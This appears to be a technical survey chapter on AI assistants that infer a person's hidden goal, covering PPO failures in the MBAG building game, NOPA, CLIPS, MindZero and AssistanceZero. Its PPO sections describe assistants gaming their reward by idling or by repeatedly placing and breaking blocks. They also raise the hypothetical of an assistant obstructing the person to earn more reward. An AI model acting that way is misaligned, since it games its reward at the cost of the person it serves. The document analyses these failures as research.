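$V$ is the reward the pair can expect from their situation, and $A^P$ and $A^A$ measure how much worse the principal's and the assistant's actions are than the best available ones. Each player can then choose an action using only its own $A$, without accounting for the immediate reward its partner earns. The split assumes that the two players' current actions affect future rewards independently, which is only roughly true. The split reduced the share of failed runs from 75% to 64%, so training remained unreliable even with two goals.

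### What theory says about joint learning

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues address the same problem differently, by having one learner change rarely while the other adapts quickly. Their game repeats a single exchange, in which the human acts and the assistant replies. The human's algorithm works out a plan for both players and changes it only occasionally. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each human action, which tries different replies and favors those that have recently earned more reward. Because the human's policy rarely changes, the assistant has time to adapt to it.

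The 63% guarantee mentioned earlier comes from thinking of the assistant's policy as a dictionary that gives one reply to each human action. The human looks up the entry that earns the most for her current goal. If $S$ is the set of entries, the reward for goal $\theta$ is

$$V_\theta(S) = \max_{(a^H, a^R) \in S} r(a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

A new entry helps only if it beats the best one already available, so the same entry tends to add less to a larger dictionary. Efficient algorithms for problems with such diminishing returns can guarantee $1 - 1/e$ of the optimal value, and under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can guarantee more here.

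With the general-purpose algorithms, the total shortfall from that level over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average shortfall per round takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code the human can use to announce a new policy, the total grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds.

The guarantee holds only if the human follows the prescribed algorithm and the assistant sees the reward after every round. It also covers only single exchanges. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions with one fixed goal, such as collecting fruit or building a house, to future work.

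### Computing a convention instead of learning one

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid joint training by computing how a person would teach, starting from how she would behave alone. Their method has four steps:

1. Model a person who works toward her goal without thinking about the robot.
2. Model a robot that interprets her actions on that assumption, and usually but not always picks the best reply.
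3. Model a person who anticipates this robot's replies and chooses the action that leads to the best result.
4. Program the real robot to respond as well as possible to this teaching person.

This resolves the ambiguity in the earlier Tetris example, where both shapes need a block at the side but only the second needs one on top. Each correct block earns +1 and each wrong one −1. Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 0.3 and the modeled robot errs as often as in one of the paper's settings. If the person wants the second shape, placing her block on top is worth about 1.76 points and placing it at the side about 1.08, because a block at the side leaves the robot unsure what to add. If she wants the first shape, a block on top is worth about −0.24 and one at the side about 0.92. The teaching person therefore places her block on top for the second shape and at the side for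 the first, so the robot can tell which shape she wants after one block.

The convention develops from ordinary building behavior, so a person might find it more natural than one that depends on a network's random starting values. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have tested this only in calculations, not with people. They prove that the resulting pair of policies is optimal if every goal has its own set of identifying actions and taking those actions does not reduce the reward.

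That condition can't hold in MBAG. Each goal needs at least one action of its own, but a player has only tens of thousands of actions to identify $10^{400}$ houses. The algorithm's running time also grows in proportion to the number of goals.

### When the human can't be fixed in advance

Training with a fixed human model avoids the instability of training two learners at once, and the assistant can't train its partner to use a private code. But the model still has to react to the assistant, as Shibata, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Assist*. They trained a simulated humanoid to support another that was too weak to balance alone. Earlier methods replayed prerecorded movements for the partner while the other figure learned to react. This doesn't work for lifting someone, because how they move depends on how the helper holds them.

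Shibata and colleagues trained both figures together instead. The two policies started from a network that could already imitate a single person's movements, so they didn't have to learn to stand and walk from scratch. The trained policies succeeded in 83% of tests on one set of recorded interactions and 73% on another. Both figures follow a reference motion, so the helper has no hidden goal to infer. This result supports joint training where two bodies affect each other continuously, but fixed policies like those in MBAG can respond to the assistant's blocks, which a recording can't do.

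### PPO in the house-building game

When the human's policy is fixed, the assistant's problem is a POMDP. Recurrent networks trained with PPO have done well on many POMDPs, so Laidlaw and colleagues tried this approach first in MBAG. In each training game, they drew a house at random, had an imitation-based human model play the builder, and updated the assistant with PPO. They tested the assistant in 1,000 games with houses it had not seen.

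The table shows the result of the basic recurrent version and three changes, each added to the ones above it.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Memory removed | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Reward only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| No assistant | 70.8% | 200 | – |

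The recurrent assistant contributed nothing. The best version built 7.2% of the house and saved the human model nine actions out of 200, but it needed three changes to the original plan to do so. The difficulty comes from the hidden goal, since the PPO builder that could see the blueprint finished almost every house.

Removing the memory helped, which is odd given how much the assistant that collected abstract shapes depended on it. One reason may be that the assistant's input includes who last changed each cell, so even without a memory it can see what the person has built and removed, though not the order of her actions or the route she took. But memory is evidently useful in MBAG if the training method can exploit it, since AssistanceZero built about 25% of the house with a memory and nothing without one.

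Laidlaw and colleagues also list results for 21 combinations of settings. The assistant built more than 1% of the house in only two of them. In the worst, it did so much damage that the pair completed only 62% of the house, less than the human model completed alone. One combination appears to be the same as the 3.5% row above, but its result is 0.0%, so small differences between versions may be due to chance in training.

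The amount of training also matters. According to the listed settings, the best PPO assistant trained for 300 rounds of 64 steps in 256 games, or about 4.9 million steps. The PPO builder that knew its goal trained for 32 million. In the first experiments with abstract shapes, each principal and assistant had about 150 million steps to learn to distinguish two goals on a 5×5 grid. AssistanceZero needed only about 8 million steps in MBAG, so PPO uses its training much less efficiently. It is unknown whether PPO would still fail with a hundred times as much training.

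### Why the assistant learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute PPO's difficulty to the noisy reward. PPO evaluates an action by the rewards that follow it, and these depend on the human's actions as well as the assistant's. Even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong and penalized, and a long game adds more randomness.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose a block has a 55% chance of being right, so that placing it earns 0.1 on average. An algorithm given only this reward would need about 400 tries to measure the average to within a standard error of 0.05. The human model also places or breaks a block about every seven or eight steps. If these actions occurred at random and each earned a point, their discounted rewards would raise the number of tries to about 870. This estimate ignores PPO's ways of reducing such noise, but it also leaves out the noise added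 by the assistant's own later actions.

Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards is that changing blocks is a bad idea. Suppose 30% of the empty cells within reach belong to the house, and the assistant picks a cell and one of nine solid materials at random. It earns +1 if both are right, 0 if only the cell is right, and −1 if the cell should stay empty:

$$0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{9} - 0.7 \approx -0.67$$

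Guessing would break even only if 90% of the cells belonged to the house. An assistant that does nothing incurs no penalty and still receives the human's points, so PPO pushes it toward building little or nothing. Once it stops placing blocks, it no longer gets the experience it could use to learn to place them well.

The recorded behavior fits this explanation. Without changes to the reward, the assistants either walked around and waited or repeatedly placed and broke the same block. Placing and breaking a block let them stay active while losing little reward, because breaking a wrong block at the next step recovered most of the penalty. PPO's bonus for varied actions may have encouraged this.

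Laidlaw and colleagues added a "block-placing loss" to give the assistant a more useful training signal. Whenever the assistant puts a block in a cell that belongs to the house, this loss pushes it toward the correct material, which the training program knows from the blueprint. The loss fades out over the first 2 million steps. With it, the assistant's share of the house rose from 3.5% to 7.2%, which suggests that the lack of useful early feedback was part of the problem.

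### Rewarding only the assistant's own blocks

The other change was to ignore the human's blocks when calculating the assistant's reward. This removes one source of noise, but the assistant is no longer playing an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant may earn more reward by preventing the human from acting so that it can do her work itself.

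Suppose ten blocks of a wall remain and the person is about to lay them. With the shared reward, the pair earn ten points whoever lays them, so the assistant should do something else. With the new reward, the assistant earns nothing if she lays them and up to ten points if it lays them first, so it could gain by standing in her way. It could also gain when she accidentally breaks a correct block that it placed, because it earns another point for putting the block back, though the house is no further along. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report any such behavior, and an assistant that builds so little would have had few chances to learn it.

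The change also makes the assistant more cautious about guessing. With the shared reward, if the person removes mistakes at once, a guess with only a 5% chance of being right breaks even. With the new reward, the assistant doesn't get its point back when the person removes a wrong block, so unless it removes the block itself, it should place one only if it is more than 50% sure. The change reduces noise but also discourages the trial and error through which an assistant in MBAG can learn what a person wants. This may be one reason the change helped so little, and it makes the experiment a weak test of how much the human's share of the reward contributes to the noise.

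### Adding a goal prediction to PPO

PPO has to use the same noisy rewards to learn both what the house will look like and how to help build it. To teach the network the first part directly, Laidlaw and colleagues added an output that predicts the block type in every cell of the finished house, and trained it on the actual blueprints. This gives the network a correct answer for every cell at every step, whether or not the assistant has earned any reward.

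Adding the prediction didn't make PPO work well. It reduced the assistant's share of the house from 7.2% to 2.8% in the best version, and the assistant built less than 1% of the house in the recurrent versions that included it.

The likely reason is that nothing connected the prediction to the choice of action. The two outputs shared most of the network, so learning to predict the house could give the policy better information. But even if the network correctly predicted a stone wall, the policy still had to learn from the rewards to put stone there.

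## Keeping an explicit belief about the person's goal

A designer can have the assistant first estimate the person's goal and then use that estimate to choose its actions, instead of having one network learn everything from the reward. The second step was missing when Laidlaw and colleagues added a goal prediction to PPO. The assistant keeps a belief about the goal, updates it whenever the person acts, and looks for help that does well across the goals that are still plausible.

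### Working backward from actions to goals

A planner takes a goal and works out suitable actions. Bayesian inverse planning runs this in reverse, using the planner to find out which goals would explain the actions a person has taken. After she has taken actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_t$, the belief in goal $\theta$ is

$$P(\theta \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto P(a_{1:t} \mid \theta, s_{1:t})\, P(\theta)$$

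$P(\theta)$ is the prior, the belief before she did anything. The other factor is the likelihood, the probability that she would act as she did if $\theta$ were her goal.

The earlier example with goals A and B used the same rule but assumed likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.3 for a left step. In a real task, the assistant has to compute these likelihoods. For each goal $\theta$, it plans as the person would if she had that goal and checks how well the plan fits her actions. It repeats this after each of her steps because the situation has changed. A full calculation could take about 165,000 planning runs in O-WAH, the simulated home with 661 goals and up to 250 steps per game, and is impossible in MBAG, with its $10^{400}$ houses.

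Planning can take a lot of computation even with very few goals. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) used a puzzle in which a person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors. Their planner could examine up to 262,144 situations from each state next to the current one. In a household test, the same kind of search was sometimes too slow and sometimes gave unstable estimates, so they replaced it with a hand-made formula that counts the items and movements still needed.

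### Acting on the likeliest goal or on the whole belief

The simplest way to use a belief is to pick the most likely goal and help as if it were certain. This can lead to the wrong action even when the belief is correct.

Suppose a robot in the gem puzzle believes there is a 40% chance that the person wants the yellow gem and a 30% chance each that she wants the blue or the green. It has time to unlock one door before she arrives. One door leads only to the yellow gem, and the other leads to both the blue and the green. Unlocking a door she needs saves her ten steps, and unlocking the other saves her none. A robot that acts on the most likely goal unlocks the yellow gem's door, which saves $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ steps on average. A robot that considers the whole belief unlocks the other door, which saves $0.6 \times 10 = 6$.

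Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a person asks a robot to unlock a red door and there are two. Their assistant chooses the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem. In general, it picks the action with the lowest expected cost:

$$a^R = \arg\min_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, Q_\theta(s, a)$$

Here $h$ is everything the assistant has observed, and $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the estimated cost of reaching goal $\theta$ if the assistant takes action $a$ now. Fern and colleagues' folder assistant averaged over goals in much the same way.

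This rule assigns no value to learning the person's goal, because it calculates each $Q_\theta$ as if the assistant were going to know the goal from the next step on. An assistant that follows it will never ask a question or move closer just to see what the person is doing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest planning over future beliefs instead, which takes more computation.

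### Guessing with a network and checking with a planner

NOPA ("neurally-guided online probabilistic assistance") is the helper that Puig and colleagues built for O-WAH. It avoids planning for all 661 goals by considering 20 guesses at a time:

1. A neural network compares the home as it was at the start with the home as it is now, and the helper draws 20 possible goals from the network's output.
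2. For each guess, a planner predicts what Alice, the simulated person, will do over the next 15 steps.
3. When Alice acts, the helper discards every guess whose predicted plan doesn't include that action.
4. When no guesses are left, or the 15 steps are over, the helper draws 20 more.

The network learned from 6,000 games in which Alice worked alone. Puig and colleagues give it only the first and current states because a helper's actions change the order of events, and a network that relied on that order might fail once Alice had help.

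The method is cruder than Bayes' rule because it treats an action as either fitting a plan or not. It also draws new guesses based only on how the home has changed, so it may lose a clue from Alice's route at the next draw if she hasn't moved anything.

To decide what to do, NOPA looks for useful subgoals instead of committing to a whole goal. A subgoal $e$ is a single fact about the home, such as a plate being on the kitchen table or in Alice's hand. With the weights used in the experiments, its value is

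$$V(e) = p(e)\,\max(L_M - L_H,\, 0) - L_H - w_m\, \Delta D(e)$$

where $p(e)$ is the share of guesses in which $e$ happens, either along the way or at the end. $L_M$ is the number of steps Alice would take to achieve $e$, and $L_H$ is the number the helper would take. The last term is a penalty for moving the home further from its original state. It also gives the helper a reason to put back things that nobody needs.

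Suppose 60% of the guesses have a plate going to the kitchen table and 40% to the coffee table. The helper could put the plate on the kitchen table in 10 steps, which would take Alice 40. This is worth $0.6 \times 30 - 10 = 8$. The helper could also hand Alice the plate in 8 steps, which she would take 25 to fetch herself. She needs to hold the plate whichever table it is for, so the 17 steps saved count in full, and this is worth $17 - 8 = 9$. The last term is about the same for both options, since each moves one plate, so the helper hands it over. If the share for the kitchen table rises to 90%, putting the plate there is worth $0.9 \times 30 - 10 = 17$, and the helper does that instead.

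Leaving everything alone scores 0, so the helper waits until something scores higher. But it doesn't need to be very sure. If a subgoal appears only in the guessed goals and not in the 15-step plans, NOPA uses 100 steps as the time Alice would take to reach it. If the helper could reach that subgoal in 20 steps, it scores above 0 once more than a quarter of the guesses include it, before counting the last term.

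In one test game, Alice was setting the kitchen table for three. When she walked toward the dishwasher at step 2, the helper stopped guessing that her goal involved food elsewhere in the kitchen. When she picked up a fork at step 8, the helper went to fetch a plate, though it didn't yet know which table she was setting or for how many people. It inferred at step 10 that she was setting the kitchen table, and later that she was setting it for three.

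### How well NOPA worked

Over 100 test games, NOPA sped Alice up more than every other method except a helper that was given the true goal. One of the other methods used the same network but acted on the most likely goal. NOPA's lead over this method was larger when the network was trained on only 300 games, which made its predictions less accurate.

Puig and colleagues take this as evidence for considering several goals. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the competing method also lacked the planner's check, and removing that check from NOPA significantly reduced its speedup.

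They also tested a helper that ignored Alice's actions and worked on whatever subgoal was most common among randomly drawn goals. It achieved little, so pursuing common subgoals was not enough without watching her. Putting unneeded objects back barely affected speed, but leaving out this step led to 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home.

### Using instructions as evidence

People often ask for help in words, which can be ambiguous on their own. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a person puts three plates on a table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant can infer which items she wants from her request and how many she needs from the number of plates.

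Their method, cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), treats an instruction as one more piece of evidence about the goal. In simplified form, the belief is

$$P(\theta \mid h) \propto P(\theta) \prod_t P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, P(u_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

where $u_t$ is what the person says at step $t$, if anything. To estimate the probability of her words, a planner first works out how she and the assistant could reach $\theta$ together. The program then lists commands that mention a few important actions from this plan, such as passing her a particular key. A language model estimates how likely she would be to express each command in the words she used.

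CLIPS updates its belief only on what the person does and says. The person's imagined plan covers both players, so if the assistant also counted its own actions as evidence, it might conclude from having stood still that she has a goal she needs no help with.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles and 25 household problems with 6 to 12 possible goals. The table compares CLIPS with versions that use only one kind of evidence. Plan length is relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means the plan was 26% longer.

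| Evidence | Probability given to the true goal, puzzles | Households | Plan length, puzzles | Households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |

No method could have reached a probability of 1 because some of the problems don't contain enough information to identify a single goal. CLIPS still chose the right help in the puzzles almost every time, with a precision and recall of 0.97. In one puzzle, it fetched a key that would work for any of three gems. People who watched the same puzzles gave the true goal a probability of 0.67, and their choices of help had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.85.

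These tests left out part of what makes assistance hard. The assistant formed its belief after watching a few actions and hearing the instructions, then kept that belief fixed while it helped. It also considered every goal in turn, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say will stop working when there are many more goals.

### Training a language model to explain actions

NOPA and CLIPS both run planners while the person works. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to propose explanations for the person's behavior and estimate how probable each action is under each one. It doesn't need a ready-made list of goals, but it has to call the model many times.

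*MindZero* trains a small language model to do the same in one pass. At every step, the model reads what has happened so far and outputs several goals, each with a probability. The training program doesn't know the true goal, so it can't mark the guesses right or wrong. It rewards the model for guesses that would explain the person's actions:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \big[\log P(a_{1:t} \mid \theta_i, s_{1:t}) + \log P(\theta_i)\big] - \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log q_i$$

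Here $\theta_i$ is one of the $N$ guesses and $q_i$ is the probability the model gives it. The first sum is high when the likely guesses are plausible goals and explain the actions well. The second part, including its minus sign, is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several guesses.

The two-goal example shows why the entropy term is needed. After one left step, the likelihood times the prior is 0.40 for A and 0.15 for B. The table gives the reward for three possible answers.

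| Answer | Reward | Reward without entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A 100% | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| A 73%, B 27% | −0.60 | −1.18 |
| A 50%, B 50% | −0.71 | −1.41 |

The entropy term makes the answer given by Bayes' rule the best one. Without the term, the best answer would be complete certainty about A, which the evidence doesn't support.

The printed formula assumes that all the guesses are different. A model that listed A twice at 50% each would score −0.22, which is higher than the score for the correct belief. The model is instructed to give varied goals, but the formula doesn't penalize repeats.

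During training, a planner supplies the likelihoods in a small grid world, and a language model with 235 billion parameters supplies them in the household tasks. The language model judges both how well a guess explains the actions and how plausible it is as a goal. Plausibility matters because a goal that includes every object in the home would explain almost anything Alice did. MindZero therefore needs no labeled goals, but its small models learn from the judgments of a much larger one.

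### MindZero's results

The table gives the percentage speedups in O-WAH and the grid world. In O-WAH, every model passed its guesses to NOPA's planner, so the differences in speedup come from the guesses. The grid world used versions of the Qwen models that accept images as input.

| Source of the guesses | O-WAH | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| A random goal | −2.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, untrained | 2.3% | 1.4% |
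| The same model after MindZero training | 19.1% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 12.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | 0.0% |

Training made a small model about as useful in O-WAH as the best large one. Its lead of 1.4 points over Gemini-3-Flash is weak evidence of a real difference, since there were only 16 test games, and stronger models have appeared since. The large models also had to answer without extended reasoning, because the helper needs to decide quickly. In a trial with people, the trained model improved on the untrained one by a similar amount.

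The method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 1.7% to 17.4%, but a 3-billion-parameter one only from 2.3% to 4.3%. The smaller Llama couldn't write its guesses in the required format, so it first had to imitate answers from the larger one. According to the paper, it probably learned to copy their poor quality along with their format.

Some details make the O-WAH result hard to interpret. The paper doesn't test NOPA's own network or a helper that knows the goal, so it is unclear how much of the possible speedup MindZero achieves. Puig and colleagues' 129% for a fully informed helper may not be comparable. MindZero's instructions also list the five types of household task, which Puig and colleagues withhold from their helpers. Although the paper describes the test apartments as different from the training ones, its appendix lists one apartment in both groups.

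When the model could name only its single best guess of the goal, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3%. The planner stayed the same, so this is better evidence for acting on several goals than NOPA's comparison with a helper that acted only on the most likely goal. Removing the plausibility judgment instead reduced the speedup to 17.0%.

Without the entropy term, it was 5.2%, worse than with a single guess. This is surprising because a model with several guesses could put all its probability on one of them, and should then do no worse than a model with only one. The entropy term may also have helped the model try out more goals during training, or the difference may partly be chance.

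### Why the large models failed in the grid world

In the grid world, a person wants to put two of eight objects next to each other, and the helper tries to work out which two and move one of them for her. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash didn't help her. Their guesses kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up before the game ended. A helper halfway between two objects will reach neither if it switches targets at every step, even if each guess is reasonable.

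Bayes' rule makes such swings less likely, because each new action only adjusts a belief based on all the earlier actions. In the two-goal example, four left steps raise the belief in A to 98%, and a right step then lowers it only to 94%. A language model that starts from scratch at each step may weigh the same history differently each time. In O-WAH, the software carried guesses from one step to the next, which may be why the same large models did much better there.

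The grid-world comparison also gave MindZero an advantage. The simulated person always went to the nearer of her two objects first. MindZero's model had this fact in its instructions, but the untrained models did not. Some of the gap may come from the extra information rather than the training.

### When the true goal is not among the candidates

A belief can only compare the goals it contains. Suppose an assistant considers only A and B, but the person wants a third goal, C, which, like A, requires her to go left. After she takes five steps left, the assistant is more than 99% sure that she wants A. The belief doesn't reveal the mistake, because its probabilities always add up to 1.

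The assistant could detect when none of its candidate goals predicts the person's actions well. NOPA does this roughly, by drawing new guesses when no predicted plan fits. But its network can only propose combinations of known placements, and MindZero's instructions in O-WAH likewise restrict the model to 11 kinds of object and five destinations.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, do without a fixed list. In their cooking tasks, a language model proposes dishes that fit what the person has said and done, and revises the proposals as she continues. Their robot can also ask her. It does so when

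$$H > C \log n$$

where $H$ is the entropy of its belief, $n$ is the number of dishes it is considering, and $C$ is the cost of interrupting her, which is highest just after a question and then falls. If the robot considers two dishes and gives them 73% and 27%, it asks once $C$ drops below about 0.85. It then picks the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most.

In tests, this robot made significantly fewer mistakes than robots that used only words or only actions. However, the rule depends on how unsure the robot is, not on how serious a mistake would be, so doubt about red or white sauce counts as much as doubt about an ingredient that could make the person ill.

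### Overconfidence and the assumed planner

An assistant can also become too sure of a goal that is on its list. It multiplies the likelihoods of successive actions, so small errors compound. Suppose a person's actions reveal nothing about whether she wants A or B, but a faulty model gives each action a probability of 0.55 under A and 0.45 under B. If the assistant starts with A and B equally likely, it is 98% sure of A after 20 actions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that AutoToM's language model can misjudge likelihoods in this way when several explanations are similar.

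CLIPS has a partial defense because it considers 33 levels of rationality for the person as well as her possible goals. If her actions look erratic, it treats them as weaker evidence of her goal. This helps when people act at random but not when they have consistent habits that the planner leaves out.

The published speedups probably understate this problem. In O-WAH, NOPA checks its guesses with the same planner that controls Alice, so the helper has an unusually accurate model of her. NOPA did about as well when ten people took Alice's place, which is reassuring, but they played only ten different games.

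Simulated people who don't adjust to the robot can make an assistant look better than it is. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) tested robots with a simulated person who does adjust, and found that earlier methods sometimes created more work than they saved. The methods it criticizes most for this predict daily routines, so the finding may not apply equally to NOPA or MindZero.

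They object to goal inference itself because these assistants help only once the belief has settled on a goal, which may be too late when there are many possible goals. This is not always true of NOPA, which can fetch plates before it knows which table they are for. But the objection would apply to any assistant in MBAG that waited until it knew the whole house. A list of 20 guesses would also be of little use in MBAG, since it would almost never contain the right house.

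NOPA's planner suggests a way around this, because it uses the probability of each placement rather than of a complete goal. An assistant in MBAG could likewise use a separate prediction for each cell, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues added to PPO. That takes only 5,760 probabilities, instead of one for every possible house. Separate probabilities can't represent that two walls will be made of the same unknown material, so the method that updates them has to raise the probability of stone in one wall when a stone block appears in the other.

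## Planning with tree search over predicted goals: AssistanceZero

AssistanceZero uses a neural network to make this update. At every step, the network predicts which block belongs in each cell of the finished house, and a tree search uses the predictions to choose the assistant's next action. Laidlaw and colleagues built AssistanceZero by extending AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that plays Go and chess better than any person.

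### What AlphaZero needs to know

Given a game position, AlphaZero's network outputs promising moves and an estimate of how well the game will go. Monte Carlo tree search starts from these moves, simulates many sequences, and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. The network then learns to imitate the search, which gives the next search better moves to start from.

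To simulate a move, the search needs the resulting position and the reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AlphaZero relies on a perfect simulator of the game's rules for this. In Go, the rules determine the board position after each stone is placed and the winner at the end.

In MBAG, the assistant can't plan from the rules alone because it doesn't know the blueprint. Suppose it considers placing a stone block in an empty cell. It knows from the rules that the block will be there afterwards, but whether the block earns +1 or −1 depends on the blueprint. The person acts at the same step, and her action also depends on the blueprint, so the assistant can't work out what the rest of the grid will look like. It can't get her action by running the human model inside the search either, because that model needs the blueprint as an input.

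AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict the goal and the person's next action from what has happened so far. It uses the ordinary rules for everything else, such as what happens to a cell when someone breaks the block in it.

### Four outputs from one network

The network's input covers every cell of the grid: the block there now, any player standing there, and the player who last changed it. Six convolutional layers combine information from nearby cells, and two recurrent layers keep a separate memory for each cell. The network has four outputs, which the literature calls heads:

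- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head gives one number, an estimate of the discounted shared reward still to come.
- The goal head gives, for each cell, the probability of each of the ten block types in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives a probability for each action the person might take next.

The goal head keeps prediction manageable by outputting 11,000 probabilities (ten block types for each of 1,100 cells) instead of one for each of the $10^{400}$ possible houses. Although the probabilities are separate, each can depend on everything that has happened anywhere in the grid.

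In one video on Laidlaw and colleagues' project page, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too high. When the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant helps her break the others. The network has to treat the removal of one block as evidence about the whole top row. It could have learned this from the training houses, where most walls are the same height all the way along.

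The human-action head has a harder task than the human model it learns to predict, because the head isn't given the blueprint. If the person is equally likely to be building either of two walls, the head should divide its probability between them.

### What the network learns from

During training, the assistant plays 256 games at once with a fixed human model, using the search to choose its actions. Every 64 steps, the program pauses the games, stores the new steps and updates the network before resuming them. Laidlaw and colleagues ran 500 of these rounds.

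For each stored step $t$, with history $h_t$, the network tries to reduce the loss

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_t = {} & \lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{MCTS}}_t \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) + \lambda_2 \big(V(h_t) - G_t\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log p(\theta \mid h_t) \\
& + \lambda_4 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid h_t) \,\|\, p_t(\theta)\big) - \lambda_5 \log p(a^H_t \mid h_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

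Here $\pi$, $V$, $p(\theta \mid h_t)$ and $p(a^H_t \mid h_t)$ are the outputs of the four heads, $\pi^{\text{MCTS}}_t$ is the distribution over actions that the search produced, and $G_t$ is the discounted reward the pair earned from step $t$ onward. The distribution $p_t(\theta)$ is the goal prediction the network made when the assistant played that step. The table explains the five terms in order.

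| Term | What it trains the network to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Give actions the same probabilities as the search | 1 |
| Value | Predict the reward the pair went on to earn | 0.01 |
| Goal | Give a high probability to the correct block in each cell | 3 |
| Goal stability | Keep the goal prediction close to the one made during play | Rises from 0 to 30 |
| Human action | Give a high probability to the action the human model took | 1 |

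The goal and human-action terms use ordinary supervised learning. The training program has the blueprint and the human model's action, so it can provide the correct labels for both at every step, even if the assistant did nothing useful. The value term also counts reward from the human's actions, so AssistanceZero, unlike the best PPO assistant, learns from the full shared reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues added the goal-stability term because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. This is probably because the stored steps come from only a few hundred houses. The program keeps the last 262,144 steps, or 16 rounds of play, from 256 games that run at once and last up to 1,500 steps each. Each round of training uses four times as many stored steps as the games have just added, so the network trains on the same blueprints repeatedly and can reduce its loss by memorizing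 them. The stability term penalizes the network if its goal prediction for a step moves far from the one it made before training on that step.

This can only partly prevent memorization, because a full game lasts about 23 rounds. By the later rounds, the network has already trained on the blueprint of the house that the pair is still building, so memorization may improve its predictions during play.

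Without the stability term, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25.2% to 18.1%, and the human model needed 167 actions instead of 154. The term probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the margins of error for the two shares overlap (±4.6 and ±5.1 points).

### One simulation

During training, the search runs 100 simulations before each of the assistant's actions. A simulation starts from the current situation and proceeds as follows:

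1. Choose an assistant action using the formula below.
2. Draw a human action at random, using the probabilities from the human-action head.
3. Apply the rules to get the next state, and estimate the reward from the predicted goal.
4. Repeat these steps until the simulation reaches a situation that no earlier simulation has visited.
5. Run the network on the new situation and store its four outputs.
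6. Use the rewards along the way and the new value estimate to update the values of the actions that led there.

The formula in the first step is the one piKL uses to model people, with the policy head in place of the clone. The search picks the assistant action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a^R) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\, \pi(a^R \mid h)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1 + N(h,a^R)}$$

As before, $Q$ is the action's average value and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The search rescales $Q$ so that the lowest value seen at that point is 0 and the highest is 1. Laidlaw and colleagues set $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$ to 1.

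Suppose the search has run nine simulations and is choosing between three actions. One of them, breaking a block, gets a bonus of $0.6 \times \sqrt{9} / 6 = 0.30$.

| Action | Policy head's probability | Times tried | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break a block | 0.6 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Place a block | 0.3 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.925 |
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

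The search tries placing a block, although the policy head gave breaking one twice the probability of being right. If this simulation returns a value of 0, the average for placing a block drops to 0.525 and its score to 0.715. Breaking a block now scores 0.716, so the next simulation tries that. The search keeps switching between actions like this as its estimates change.

An action the search has never tried has no average of its own, so it starts with the average over all simulations from that situation, which is 0.49 in the table.

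### Estimating the reward without the blueprint

To estimate the reward for a simulated step, the search averages over the possible houses:

$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, p(\theta \mid h')$$

where $h'$ is the history after both players have acted. No computer could add up $10^{400}$ terms. But placing a block changes only one cell, and every house with the same block in that cell gives the same reward, so the search needs only the probabilities for that cell.

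Suppose the cell is stone with probability $p$ and otherwise empty. Placing stone there earns +1 if the plan has stone and −1 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

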